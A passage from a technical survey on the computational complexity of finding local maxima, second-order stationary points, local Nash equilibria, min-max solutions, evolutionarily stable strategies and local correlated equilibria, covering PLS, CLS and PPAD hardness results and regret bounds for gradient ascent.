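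The rest of the square is lower and leads up to the ridges. The land rises inward from the edges, then eastward to a path near the eastern side. This path leads south to a corridor along the bottom, which runs west and joins the foot of each ridge. No ascent path can therefore end at the boundary.

The map has about 36 × 4^n unit cells, but evaluating f at a point requires only the data at the corners of one cell, which a constant number of calls to C provides. On each cell, f is a polynomial of degree five in each variable, chosen so that values, gradients and second derivatives match along the edges. Shrinking a map N cells wide to the unit square makes the tolerance τ proportional to 1/N⁴. The proof requires N to be at least 10⁴⁰, which puts τ below 10⁻²²⁵. Such precision has no practical use, so the theorem is evidence against algorithms that gain digits with little computation, but it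 does not affect ordinary numerical work.

### Saddles are unavoidable

If every KKT point on this map yielded a solution of Iter, the construction would reduce a PLS-complete problem to a problem in CLS, and PLS would equal CLS. Most researchers do not expect PLS to equal CLS, so the map should contain KKT points that do not yield a solution. Topology gives another reason to expect such points in the example. When the gradient points inward all along the boundary of a square, and a smooth function has only isolated, non-degenerate critical points, the total number of peaks and pits is exactly one more than the number of saddles. Two peaks therefore require at least one saddle.

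The construction allows these extra points but makes f curve upward there in some direction. Outside the cells that contain the intended peaks, every point of the original map where the gradient is shorter than 10⁻¹⁰ has curvature above 10⁻¹⁰ in some direction. Kontogiannis and colleagues sort the cells into eleven types, cover each type with small rectangles, and prove a bound on the gradient or the curvature for each rectangle. Only five types, which occur where the corridor, the ridges and the lower ground meet, need the curvature bound.

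Finding points that pass the face test also belongs to PLS, so it is PLS-complete. The paper shows membership by turning Lu and colleagues' algorithm into a local search. Some of that algorithm's steps run into a constraint without raising f, so the value of a state is f minus a small penalty for each dimension of the face that contains the point, which makes every step an improvement. After each step, a rounding procedure moves the point to a nearby one with a short description, so the coordinates don't keep growing longer. The rounding keeps every active constraint active.

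When d is fixed, the feasible-direction test is easy to check, because a polytope with m constraints has at most (m + 1)^d sets of up to d constraints to try. Finding a point that passes the test is therefore also PLS-complete in every fixed dimension d ≥ 2.

### No continuous rule finds these points

In projected gradient ascent, the next point depends continuously on the current one, and the method stops only near KKT points. Kontogiannis and colleagues show that no similar rule works for second-order stationary points unless PLS = CLS. Their result covers any rule that can be computed efficiently, is continuous with a known bound on how fast it changes, and barely moves a point only if that point is a solution. Finding a point that the rule barely moves is a Brouwer problem, which is in PPAD. If such a rule existed, PLS would therefore be contained in PPAD and would equal CLS. The argument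 does not depend on how many steps the rule takes, so the result applies to slow rules as well as fast ones.

The function −(x² − 1)² on [−2, 2] shows the difficulty in one variable. It has local maxima at −1 and 1 and a local minimum at 0. A rule that always moves uphill moves points just below 0 to the left and points just above 0 to the right. If the rule is continuous, it must leave 0 fixed, even though 0 is a local minimum. The rule that moves x to (x + 1)/2 avoids this by moving points toward the maximum at 1, but it moves downhill from −1, and it works only because we already know where a maximum is.

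With two variables, we cannot always choose an upward-curving direction continuously. The function −x³/6 + xy²/2 has curvatures 1 and −1 at every point of the unit circle. If we follow the upward-curving direction continuously once around the circle, it points the opposite way when we return to the start.

Lu and colleagues' algorithm is not affected, because it switches abruptly between gradient steps and curvature steps. Cubic regularisation is not affected either, because it may have to choose between two equally good steps.

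### A quadratic that encodes locally best cuts

When the number of variables grows, finding a point that passes the face test is PLS-hard, even for quadratics. The reduction is from local Max-Cut, where the task is to take a graph with whole-number edge weights and find a cut that can't be improved by moving a single vertex to the other side. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that this problem is PLS-complete.

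For x in [0,1]^d, let C(x) be the sum of w_ij(xᵢ(1 − xⱼ) + xⱼ(1 − xᵢ)) over the edges, where w_ij is the weight of the edge between i and j. At a corner of the box, C(x) is the weight of the cut that the 0s and 1s define. Up to a scaling factor, the function to maximise is

2C(x) − Σxᵢ(1 − xᵢ).

The first term is linear in each variable separately, and the second adds a curvature of 2 along every coordinate. A point with a coordinate strictly between 0 and 1 therefore fails the face test, because that coordinate can move both ways, and only corners can pass. If switching vertex i changes the weight of the cut by Δ, the slope from the corner into the box along coordinate i is 2Δ − 1. This is positive when the switch improves the cut, since Δ is then at least 1, and negative otherwise. The points that pass are therefore exactly the cuts that no single switch improves.

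In a triangle with weights 5 on ab, 3 on ac and 1 on bc, the corner (0, 0, 1) puts c on its own and gives a cut of weight 4. Switching a raises the weight to 6, so the slope along that coordinate is 2 and the corner is not a KKT point. The corner (1, 0, 0) gives a cut of weight 8. Switching a, b or c lowers the weight by 8, 4 or 2, so the slope away from the corner is negative along every coordinate and the corner is a KKT point.

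As with bilinear functions, the problem is hard only if the weights can be large.

### Approximate local maximisers in few variables

These results concern stationary points, but they also have implications for (ε, δ)-local maximisers in fixed dimension. If the Hessian is ρ-Lipschitz, second derivatives can certify an (ε, δ)-local maximiser with ε of order ρδ³.

If ε is at least a constant fraction of ρδ³, we can adapt an argument that Kontogiannis and colleagues use for two-player games. We cover the neighbourhood of x with small cubes, find the best point of the quadratic approximation in each, and move to the best of these points if it gains at least ε/2. If the cubes are small enough and no such point exists, x is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser. For fixed d the number of cubes is constant, so finding an (ε, δ)-local maximiser reduces to LocalOpt and is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, unlike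 the problem in many variables. In one variable the cubes are intervals, and a binary search over them finds a solution in polynomial time.

The problem is PLS-hard in two variables. On the Iter map, for small enough δ, every point that does not reveal a solution has a move of length δ that gains more than aδ²/3, where a is a tiny number proportional to 1/N³. With δ = a, this gain is more than δ³/3, so every (δ³/3, δ)-local maximiser reveals a solution.

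When the error ε is far below δ³, the problem becomes NP-hard again, even in one variable. Kontogiannis and colleagues show this for games, and a simpler version of their construction works for a single function. It starts with a logical formula in n variables and divides an interval of length δ into 2^n cells, one for each truth assignment. It places a small bump in each cell whose assignment satisfies the formula, then repeats this pattern along [0,1]. Every neighbourhood of radius δ contains the full pattern. So if the formula is satisfiable and ε is below the height of the bumps, an (ε, δ)-local maximiser must lie on a bump, and its cell gives a satisfying assignment.

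A bump of width δ/2^n whose second derivative changes at a rate of at most 1 can be only about a small constant times δ³/2^(3n) high. For any c > 0, this height exceeds δ^(3+c) if δ is small enough, and such a δ can be written with a number of digits proportional to n. The second derivatives at a point give no information about a bump many cells away, so an algorithm would have to examine exponentially many cells or reason about the formula.

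The table lists these results for bounded functions whose smoothness constants are part of the input. In the third column, 1/ε and 1/δ (or 1/τ for stationary points) are at most polynomial in the input size. In the last column, they may be exponentially large.

| Variables | Task | Moderate precision | Exponential precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | KKT or second-order stationary point | polynomial time | polynomial time |
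| One | (ε, δ)-local maximiser, ε about δ³ | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Any fixed number | (ε, δ)-local maximiser, ε = δ^(3+c) | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Fixed, two or more | KKT point on a polytope | polynomial time | CLS-complete |
| Fixed, two or more | short gradient on the whole space | polynomial time | PLS-complete |
| Fixed, two or more | second-order stationary point, either test | polynomial time | PLS-complete |
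| Fixed, two or more | (ε, δ)-local maximiser, ε about δ³ | polynomial time | PLS-hard, reduces to LocalOpt |
| Growing | KKT point on a polytope | polynomial time | CLS-complete, even for quadratics |
| Growing | second-order stationary point, face test | polynomial time | PLS-complete, even for quadratics |
| Growing | (ε, δ)-local maximiser, ε ≤ δ²/(16d²) | NP-hard | NP-hard |

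## What follows for local Nash equilibria?

In a game, each player i chooses a strategy xᵢ, a point in a polytope, to maximise a payoff uᵢ that depends on the strategy profile, the list of all players' strategies. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their payoff by changing only their own strategy. Classical theory assumes that each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Cai and colleagues study games without this assumption, which arise when neural networks compute the players' strategies or payoffs.

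We call such a game smooth if each player's payoff is G-Lipschitz and L-smooth in their own strategy when the other players' strategies are fixed. An (ε, δ)-local Nash equilibrium is a profile where no player can gain more than ε by changing their own strategy by at most δ. Equivalently, each xᵢ is an (ε, δ)-local maximiser of uᵢ when the other strategies are fixed.

A game with one player is a maximisation problem, so the clique reduction shows that finding an (ε, δ)-local Nash equilibrium is NP-hard for ε ≤ δ²/(16d²). Adding players with constant payoffs extends this to any number of players. But with two or more active players, an equilibrium may not exist.

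### A game with no local equilibrium

A runner chooses a number x and a chaser chooses a number y, both between −1 and 1. The runner wants to maximise (x − y)², and the chaser wants to minimise it. Let δ be at most 1, and let t be the distance between x and y.

If t ≥ δ, the chaser can move δ closer, which lowers the squared distance by 2tδ − δ², and this is at least δ². If t < δ, the chaser can move onto x, which lowers the squared distance by t².

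The runner can move away by δ if there is room, which gains 2tδ + δ². Otherwise the runner is within δ of an endpoint, and can move δ the other way because the interval has length 2 and δ is at most 1. When t < δ, this move takes the runner past the chaser to a point δ − t beyond it, which gains (δ − t)² − t² = δ² − 2tδ.

So for t < δ, the chaser can gain t² and the runner can gain at least δ² − 2tδ. The first amount increases with t and the second decreases, and they are equal at t = (√2 − 1)δ ≈ 0.41δ, where both are (√2 − 1)²δ² ≈ 0.17δ². Some player can therefore gain at least this much at every profile, so no (ε, δ)-local Nash equilibrium exists for any smaller ε.

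The bound is exact. For δ = 0.1, when the runner is against the wall at x = 1 and the chaser is at y ≈ 0.959, each player's best move gains about 0.0017. This profile is therefore an equilibrium for ε ≈ 0.0017 and for no smaller ε. The wall is essential because a runner with room on both sides can always gain at least δ².

Local equilibria are again guaranteed to exist in the first-order regime. Suppose every player moves at the same time to the feasible point closest to xᵢ + ∇uᵢ/L, where ∇uᵢ is the gradient of uᵢ in the player's own variables. If these gradients vary continuously with the whole profile, the combined move is a continuous map from a bounded convex set to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some profile unchanged. Each player is then at a KKT point of their own payoff, and by Taylor's bound nobody can gain more than Lδ²/2 by moving a distance of at most δ. In the chase,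 L is 2, so this bound is δ². The unchanged profiles are those with x = y. There the runner could gain δ² by moving a distance δ in either direction, but this can't be detected from the gradients, which are zero for both players.

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also hard, which we can show by combining the chase with the clique functions. Player 1 chooses a point z with nonnegative coordinates and Σzᵢ ≤ 1, and receives f_k(z) with k = r − ½. Players 2 and 3 play the chase with both payoffs multiplied by min(1, 2Σzᵢ/δ). Let ε = δ²/(16d²).

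- If the graph has a clique of r vertices, every acceptable z has size above δ/2. The multiplier is then 1, players 2 and 3 never settle, and the game has no equilibrium.
- If it has no such clique, z = 0 is a global maximiser for player 1 and the multiplier is 0, so any x and y complete an equilibrium.

A polynomial-time test for existence would therefore solve the clique problem. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding existence is NP-hard when δ is large enough to cover the whole feasible set, even for two players with opposite payoffs and a constant ε.

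### Several players in the first-order regime

Gradient ascent quickly finds an (ε, δ)-local maximiser for one player when ε is above Lδ²/2. The corresponding problem with two players is already PPAD-hard, and the proof does not use curvature.

In a bimatrix game, each of two players has a finite list of actions and chooses a probability for each. Payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, so L = 0. Any two probability distributions are at most √2 apart. If a player could gain g by switching to their best strategy, then moving a fraction δ/√2 of the way there would cover a distance of at most δ and gain gδ/√2. At an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium this gain is at most ε, so g is at most √2ε/δ. With δ = 0.01 and ε = δ², no player can gain more than about 0.014 by any change of strategy. Such a local equilibrium is therefore an approximate global one. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in 2009 that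 finding approximate global equilibria is PPAD-hard, even when the error is inverse-polynomial, and Cai and colleagues use this argument to extend the result to local equilibria.

If the two players' payoffs in a bimatrix game are exactly opposite, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. This raised the hope that opposite payoffs would also make equilibria easier to find when the payoffs are not concave. One player then maximises a function f(x, y) over x while the other minimises it over y, as in training one neural network to withstand another.

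Gradient methods can cycle on such problems. One example is (x − y)² on the corners of [0,1]², where x maximises and y minimises. From (0, 0) the x player moves to (1, 0), the y player to (1, 1), the x player to (0, 1) and the y player back to (0, 0). Each move improves the payoff of the player who makes it, and the function takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. If both players maximised the same function, each move would raise its value, so the path could never return to its start. Daskalakis and colleagues identify this as the main difference between the two problems. The proof that finding KKT points is in PLS relies on improving steps running out, so it fails when the players have opposite payoffs. Only the fixed-point argument still applies, and it places the problem in PPAD.

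They proved that the problem is also PPAD-hard in the first-order regime, even when L, G, 1/ε and 1/δ are polynomial in the dimension. An algorithm that can only query f and its gradient needs exponentially many queries, whereas gradient ascent on a single objective needs only polynomially many. But their proof relies on coupled constraints, which tie one player's feasible choices to the other's.

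### Why coupled constraints helped

Suppose we want to find a point z that does not change when we move from z to the feasible point closest to z − F(z), where F is a function for which such points are hard to find. Let x maximise and y minimise

F(x)·(y − x).

When x and y are close together, both players improve by moving along −F(x), so if a constraint keeps them close, they stop only near a point of the kind we want. Without the constraint, x and y can move apart, and the x player's gradient then includes the derivative of F times y − x, which can be as large as F itself.

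*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness for bilinear functions when the two players face different coupled constraints. If each player instead has a separate polytope, linear programming solves the bilinear problem.

The question for separate polytopes, known as product constraints, stayed open until *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard on the box, again with 1/ε, L and G polynomial in the dimension. The obstacle was that if one player gains by staying close to the other, the other gains by moving away. The paper's construction lets the players separate and assigns a meaning to the separation.

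The reduction starts from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a circuit whose wires may form loops. The task is to label each node 0, 1 or undefined so that every gate is satisfied. Each node gets a pair of vectors, one for each player, and we read its label as 1 if the vectors are far apart and 0 if they are close. For each node, the payoff contains the term F(x)·(y − x) multiplied by the label that the node's gate requires.

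If the gate should output 0, the term vanishes, leaving a multiple of ‖x − y‖², as in the chase. Its gradient pushes both players in the same direction, so x and y are close together at equilibrium and the label is 0. If the gate should output 1, then at equilibrium either x and y are far apart and the label is 1 as required, or they are close together and x gives one of the hard-to-find points for F. An equilibrium thus solves at least one of two PPAD-hard problems.

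Feedback complicates this because the distance at a node also affects the gates it feeds, which adds an unknown multiple Δ of ‖x − y‖² to the node's own incentives. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore give each node n copies of its pair of vectors and add a term Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² to copy i, with the numbers Mᵢ evenly spaced on both sides of zero. In copy i, the distance between the vectors is at most about 1/|Mᵢ + Δ|. The sum of these distances over all copies grows only like log n, and so does Δ. The range of the Mᵢ grows in proportion to n, so in some copies Mᵢ nearly cancels Δ and the argument works.

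### How simple can the function be?

The payoff in that proof includes smooth versions of logical gates. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove PPAD-hardness without these gates, for quadratics on the box, even if no variable appears squared and each variable appears in at most three terms. They first prove hardness for cubics, then replace each cube x³ with a quadratic in x and some auxiliary variables whose derivative in x stays close to 3x². To remove the squares, they replace x² with a product of two copies of x and use an extra variable belonging to the opponent to force the copies to agree.

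The accuracy is inverse-polynomial, and gradient ascent easily solves the single-objective version of the problem at that accuracy. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for quadratics from games between two teams, in which teammates share a payoff but choose separately. Finding an approximate equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-complete even with two players on each team. If only one player in a two-player game has a non-concave payoff, however, there are algorithms that run in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

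*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) extends the query lower bound to the box, showing that the number of queries must be exponential in 1/ε or in d.

With few variables, the question is again whether an algorithm can be polynomial in the number of digits of ε. If one player has two variables, the problem already includes finding KKT points on a square, which is CLS-hard. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) show in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the remaining case, in which each player controls one number in [0,1], is also CLS-hard. They also show that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε queries. Ignoring constants, this is a million queries at ε = 10⁻¹², while binary search on a function of one variable needs about 40. The problem's exact complexity is unknown, but it lies between CLS and PPAD.

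### Two players who want the same thing

If all players share one payoff, an equilibrium always exists, because nobody can improve on the global maximum. A local equilibrium can be worse than a local maximiser, since it only rules out gains from moves by one player at a time. For f(x, y) = (x − ½)(y − ½) on the unit square, neither player gains anything by moving alone from (½, ½), but a joint move of length δ along the diagonal x = y gains δ²/2.

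Kontogiannis and colleagues classify these games when two players each choose a number in [0,1] and f, its gradient and its second derivatives all change at a rate of at most 1. In the table, c and γ are positive constants, and the examples use c = 1 and δ = 0.001.

| Error | Example | Finding a local equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| ε ≥ δ | 10⁻³ | trivial, since every profile qualifies |
| δ² ≤ ε < δ | 10⁻⁶ | CLS-complete |
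| ε = cδ^(2+γ), γ ≤ 1 | 10⁻⁹ | PLS-hard, reduces to LocalOpt |
| ε = cδ^(2+γ), γ > 1 | 10⁻¹² | FP^NP-complete |

These results concern algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of ε and δ, because a grid search is enough for moderate precision.

The boundaries come from Taylor's bound. Predicting f from its slope leaves an error of order δ², and also using second derivatives reduces this to order δ³. At a KKT point with tolerance δ/2, a player who moves alone by δ gains at most δ²/2 from the slope and δ²/2 from the curvature, so first-order methods can achieve ε = δ². Conversely, at a (δ², δ)-local equilibrium no player can have a slope above 3δ/2 in a direction with room to move by δ, because the move would gain more than 3δ²/2 − δ²/2 = δ². Finding such an equilibrium is therefore equivalent to finding a KKT point, which is CLS-complete.

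For errors well below δ², the curvature along each player's coordinate matters. The hardness proof reuses the landscape that encodes the problem Iter. This landscape works for games because it curves upward along a coordinate axis at every unwanted point with a short gradient, so a single player can gain by moving along that axis. In the other direction, the reduction to LocalOpt uses a local search that stops only at profiles that pass an easy test. Some equilibria fail this test, and recognising an arbitrary equilibrium in this range can be co-NP-hard.

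Once ε is far below δ³, a neighbourhood can contain exponentially many bumps, as it can for a single function of one variable. FP^NP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call a subroutine that answers any yes-or-no question in NP. Such an algorithm can find a local equilibrium by taking a nearly highest point on a fine grid, which it locates by repeatedly checking whether any grid point has at least a given value.

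To prove hardness, Kontogiannis and colleagues start from the problem of finding the numerically largest satisfying assignment of a logical formula. They again give each satisfying assignment a bump, with higher bumps for larger assignments. Two variables, for example, have four assignments, numbered 0 to 3. If only 1 and 2 satisfy the formula, their bumps have heights proportional to 2 and 3, and at equilibrium both players must be on a bump for assignment 2.

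The table does not settle the complexity for every error ε. The CLS result requires ε to be at least δ², though the same argument works for ε = cδ² with any constant c > ½. The PLS result requires ε to shrink faster than δ² by some fixed power, so neither result covers an error such as δ²/10.

### Trembling hands in potential games

Potential games generalise games with shared payoffs. When one player alone changes strategy in a potential game, a single function rises by exactly that player's gain. The usual examples are finite games, such as those in which drivers choose routes through a road network. Finding an equilibrium without randomisation is PLS-complete when the game has a short description, and finding an approximate equilibrium in randomised strategies is CLS-complete.

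Some equilibria are unreasonable. Suppose two players each receive 1 if both choose their first action and 0 otherwise. If they choose it with probabilities x and y, each player's expected payoff is xy. The profile (0, 0) is an equilibrium because neither player alone can improve on 0. This is also the corner of x₁x₂ that passes the face test although the function rises along the diagonal. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium excludes (0, 0). A perfect equilibrium is a limit of approximate equilibria in which every player chooses every action with at least a small probability, as if by mistake. If y is slightly positive, the best response is x = 1, so only (1, 1) is perfect. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium also requires players to make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff.

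This refinement does not remove every saddle. When the payoff is (x − ½)(y − ½), the profile (½, ½) is perfect, because both players already use every action and are indifferent between them.

*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding refined equilibria is mostly no harder than finding ordinary ones. Without randomisation, finding a perfect or proper equilibrium is PLS-complete. With randomisation, both problems are in CLS if each player's payoff is a sum over pairwise interactions, because the equilibria can be found by taking gradient steps on a version of the game where players are forced to make mistakes. For three players with identical payoffs, however, it is NP-hard to check whether a given profile is perfect. A good approximation may also require extremely rare mistakes, since in some three-player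 games an approximate perfect equilibrium with mistakes of probability 2^(−2ⁿ) is still a constant distance from every exact one.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists use a different refinement, the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In a large population, individuals of several types meet in pairs, and Aᵢⱼ is the payoff to type i when it meets type j. A mixture x of types is an ESS if a small group with any other mixture z does worse than the rest of the population. Formally, zᵀAx ≤ xᵀAx for every z, and zᵀAz < xᵀAz whenever the two sides are equal for some z ≠ x.

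If A is symmetric, the evolutionarily stable strategies (ESS) are exactly the strict local maximisers of xᵀAx on the simplex, the points where the function is larger than at every other point nearby. Moving from x a fraction t of the way towards another point z changes the function by 2t·vᵀAx + t²·vᵀAv, where v = z − x. The ESS conditions require vᵀAx ≤ 0 and, if it equals 0, vᵀAv < 0. So for small t the function falls in every feasible direction, either to first order or through its curvature.

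Conitzer (2018), in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, recalls the classic example in which two Doves get 1 each, two Hawks lose 1 each, and a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 2 while the Dove gets 0. The only ESS is half Doves and half Hawks. The payoff matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, −1), so it is not symmetric. But adding a constant to a column raises every type's payoff against that opponent equally, so the ESS conditions don't change. Adding 2 to the Hawk column gives the symmetric matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). For a mixture x with shares a and b, xᵀAx = 1 + 2ab, which is largest when both shares are ½.

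This trick works for any two types but can fail for three. *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, by Etessami and Lochbihler, uses rock–paper–scissors with tie payoff *a*. For *a* < 1, the only symmetric equilibrium is the equal mixture. The mixture's advantage over an invader that differs from it by *v* is −*a*‖*v*‖², so it is an ESS only if *a* is negative. With the usual tie payoff of 0, the game has no ESS.

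Etessami and Lochbihler proved that deciding whether a game has an ESS is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard. *A Note on the Computational Hardness of Evolutionary Stable Strategies* (Nisan, 2006) gives a much shorter proof. Its payoff matrix is symmetric, so the proof also applies to strict local maximisers. The game has one type for each vertex of a graph, with payoffs 1 for adjacent pairs, 0 for non-adjacent pairs and ½ on the diagonal, as in Bomze's function. An additional type 0 gets payoff a = 1 − 1/(2k) against every type, and every type gets a against it.

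If the vertices together have share s, and g is the value of Bomze's function when we rescale their shares to add up to 1, then

xᵀAx = a + s²(g − a).

Since g is at most 1 − 1/(2ω), this is the clique construction on the pyramid again, with type 0 at the tip.

- If ω < k, g is always below a, and type 0 alone is an ESS.
- If ω > k, type 0 is not an ESS, but an equal mixture over a largest clique is.
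- If ω = k, the function is constant on the line from type 0 to a largest clique, and moving towards type 0 never lowers it, so there is no ESS.

Recognising an ESS is therefore co-NP-complete, and this game has one exactly when ω ≠ k. When ω = k, the function still has local maximisers, but none is strict.

Avramopoulos (2015), in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, applies this result to the replicator dynamic, the standard model in which a type's share grows when its payoff is above the population's average. For symmetric matrices, the ESSs are exactly the mixtures to which the population returns after any small disturbance, so recognising such mixtures is also co-NP-complete.

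Conitzer showed that deciding whether a general game has an ESS is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of questions of the form "is there a choice such that a checkable condition holds for every reply?" Here the choice is a mixture and the reply is an invader. In the reduction, the mixture selects some groups of a graph's vertices, and an invader succeeds if the selected groups contain a clique of k vertices. Conitzer duplicates the other types so that they cannot be part of an ESS, since a type can never repel an exact copy of itself.

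His matrix is not symmetric, and adding constants to its columns cannot make it symmetric. Nisan's result therefore gives the best lower bound among these for deciding whether xᵀAx has a strict local maximiser, and the exact complexity could be anywhere between that bound and Σ₂ᵖ.

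## Can correlated equilibria avoid the hardness?

Local Nash equilibria may not exist when ε is well below order δ². When ε is of order δ², they do exist, but finding them is PPAD-hard. Both difficulties come from requiring a single strategy profile that satisfies every player at once, so we can look for a probability distribution over profiles instead.

In the chase from the previous section, the runner chooses x in [−1,1] to maximise (x − y)² and the chaser chooses y in [−1,1] to minimise it. No pair (x, y) is a local equilibrium for small ε. But suppose the chaser stays at 0 and the runner picks −1 or 1 with equal probability. The runner's payoff is then x², which is largest at −1 and 1, so the runner can't gain by any change. A chaser at y expects a squared distance of 1 + y², which is smallest at 0, so the chaser can't gain either.

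The runner and the chaser choose independently here. More generally, the players' choices may depend on one another, as when a traffic light stops one driver and lets another go.

### Equilibria against a set of rules

A strategy modification for player i is a function φ that maps each strategy xᵢ in their polytope to a strategy φ(xᵢ) in the same polytope. Φ specifies a set of modifications for each player. A mediator draws a strategy profile from a distribution σ and tells each player only their own part of it. The distribution σ is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by more than ε by applying one of their modifications to every recommendation while the other players follow their recommendations.

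If Φ contains only constant rules, which ignore the recommendation, a Φ-equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. If Φ contains every rule, it is a correlated equilibrium. Both are NP-hard to compute when payoffs are not concave, because in a one-player game both equilibria put all their probability on global maximisers. An exact equilibrium may also be impossible to write as a finite list. Cai and colleagues recall Samuel Karlin's smooth zero-sum game on [0,1], whose only equilibrium spreads each player's choice over the whole interval. They therefore focus on δ-local rules, which never move a strategy by more than δ.

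The equilibrium requirement can be weak because a player must apply the same rule to every recommendation. Take a single player with payoff −x²/2 on [−1,1] and a distribution that picks −½ or ½ with equal probability. Shifting both points by v helps one and hurts the other, and the average payoff falls by v²/2. The distribution is therefore an exact equilibrium against all shifts of up to ½, although a step of 0.1 towards 0 from either point gains 0.045. It is not an equilibrium if the player can also use a rule that moves every point a tenth of the way to 0, since that raises the payoff at both points.

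### Low regret gives an equilibrium

Suppose the players repeat the game for T rounds. A player's regret for a rule φ is the extra payoff they would have received by playing φ(xᵢ) instead of xᵢ in every round, with everyone else's choices unchanged. Their Φ-regret is the largest regret over the rules in Φ.

Greenwald and Jafari introduced this notion in *A General Class of No-Regret Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* and linked it to equilibria. If every player's Φ-regret after T rounds is at most R, then choosing one of the T rounds uniformly at random and recommending its profile gives an (R/T)-approximate Φ-equilibrium, because a player's expected gain from φ under this distribution is the regret for φ divided by T.

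Finding a local Nash equilibrium is hard because it requires finding a fixed point, but this approach works even if players with low regret never settle down. Each player also needs to know only their own payoffs.

For δ-local rules, Taylor's bound simplifies the task further. If g is the gradient of a player's payoff in their own variables, replacing x by φ(x) gains at most

g·(φ(x) − x) + Lδ²/2.

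So it is enough to have low regret when the payoff in each round is the linear function g·x. If every player's linear regret is at most R, the distribution of play is an (R/T + Lδ²/2)-approximate Φ-equilibrium. Gradient ascent cannot avoid the extra Lδ²/2. In the chase, if both players start at 0, they never move, although the runner could gain Lδ²/2.

### Gradient ascent against shifts

Suppose every player runs projected gradient ascent on their own payoff, with step size η instead of 1/L. Let D be the diameter of the player's polytope, and suppose |g| ≤ G. Cai and colleagues analyse two infinite sets of δ-local rules.

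- A shift sends x to the feasible point closest to x + v, for a fixed vector v of length at most δ. With a suitable η, the regret is at most 2G√(δ(δ + D)T).
- An interpolation moves x a fixed fraction λ ≤ δ/D of the way towards a fixed strategy x′. The regret is at most 2δG√T.

Martin Zinkevich (2003) proved that gradient ascent has regret of order GD√T against constant rules. The bound for interpolations follows because, with linear payoffs, moving a fraction λ of the way to x′ earns λ times the gain from moving all the way.

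Shifts need a new argument because Zinkevich's proof tracks the distance to one fixed target, while the target φ(x) of a shift moves with x. We can track a different quantity,

M(x) = the minimum of ½‖y − x‖² − v·y over feasible y.

Completing the square shows that the minimum occurs at y = φ(x). Now take one step from x to x⁺ and let p = φ(x). Since p is a feasible candidate in the definition of M(x⁺),

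M(x⁺) ≤ ½‖x⁺ − p‖² − v·p.

Projection onto a convex set never takes a point farther from a member of the set, so ‖x⁺ − p‖ ≤ ‖x + ηg − p‖. Expanding the square gives

M(x⁺) ≤ M(x) − η g·(p − x) + η²G²/2.

The term g·(p − x) is the linear regret in this round. When we add up all T rounds, the values of M cancel except for the first and the last, so the total regret is at most

(M(first) − M(last))/η + ηG²T/2.

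M(x) lies between −v·x − δ²/2 and −v·x, so the difference in the numerator is at most δD + δ²/2. Setting η = √(δ(δ + D))/(G√T) gives a total of at most 1.5G√(δ(δ + D)T), which is within the stated bound.

For G = L = D = 1 and δ = 0.1, the unavoidable error Lδ²/2 is 0.005. The stated bounds guarantee that the regret adds at most another 0.005 after 17,600 rounds for shifts and 1,600 for interpolations. These numbers do not depend on the number of players.

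Two refinements speed this up. On a box, a player can replace D by a quantity of order δ by playing only within δ of the two ends of each coordinate's range and treating the two end pieces as one short interval. The second refinement applies when every player learns by gradient steps, so that payoffs change slowly from one round to the next. The optimistic gradient method then uses the last gradient as a forecast of the next one. If each player's gradient is Lipschitz in the whole profile, this lowers the number of rounds needed for shifts from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε^(4/3).

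### Which other rules does gradient ascent handle?

The proof uses only one fact about shifts, that φ(x) minimises ½‖y − x‖² + h(y) over feasible y, with h(y) = −v·y. *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) allows almost any function h, including non-convex and discontinuous ones, and calls the resulting rules proximal. M then varies by at most D²/2, so with η = D/(G√T) the regret is at most GD√T against all proximal rules at once. If h is zero at one point and infinite elsewhere, the rule is constant, so Zinkevich's theorem is a special case. Another choice of h gives the rule that moves every strategy to the nearest point of a given closed set.

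For non-concave games, the result is that gradient ascent reaches an (ε + Lδ²/2)-approximate equilibrium against all δ-local proximal rules in order 1/ε² rounds.

A rule is proximal exactly when it sends each point to the gradient (or, at kinks, a subgradient) of some convex function at that point, so rotations are not proximal. Suppose a player moves in the unit disc, starting on its edge, and the payoff gradient always has length 1 and points anticlockwise along the edge. Gradient ascent circles for ever. A rule that rotates the disc anticlockwise by an angle θ would gain sin θ in every round, so the regret against it grows in proportion to T.

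Cai and colleagues found the same failure for a rule much like a shift. The rule moves x in a fixed direction but stops at the boundary instead of sliding along it. On a thin triangle, gradient ascent has regret of order δT against such a rule when the payoffs push the player around the edge. Cai and colleagues leave open whether another algorithm does better.

Other methods can still handle rotations. Cai and colleagues' 2025 paper credits Daskalakis, Gabriele Farina and others with an efficient algorithm for concave games that has low regret against every affine rule x → Ax + b. The algorithm is much more complicated than gradient ascent, which covers only the affine rules with a symmetric matrix A. Interpolating towards Ax + b instead of a fixed x′ gives δ-local rules, so the linearisation argument extends this algorithm to non-concave games with an extra error of Lδ²/2.

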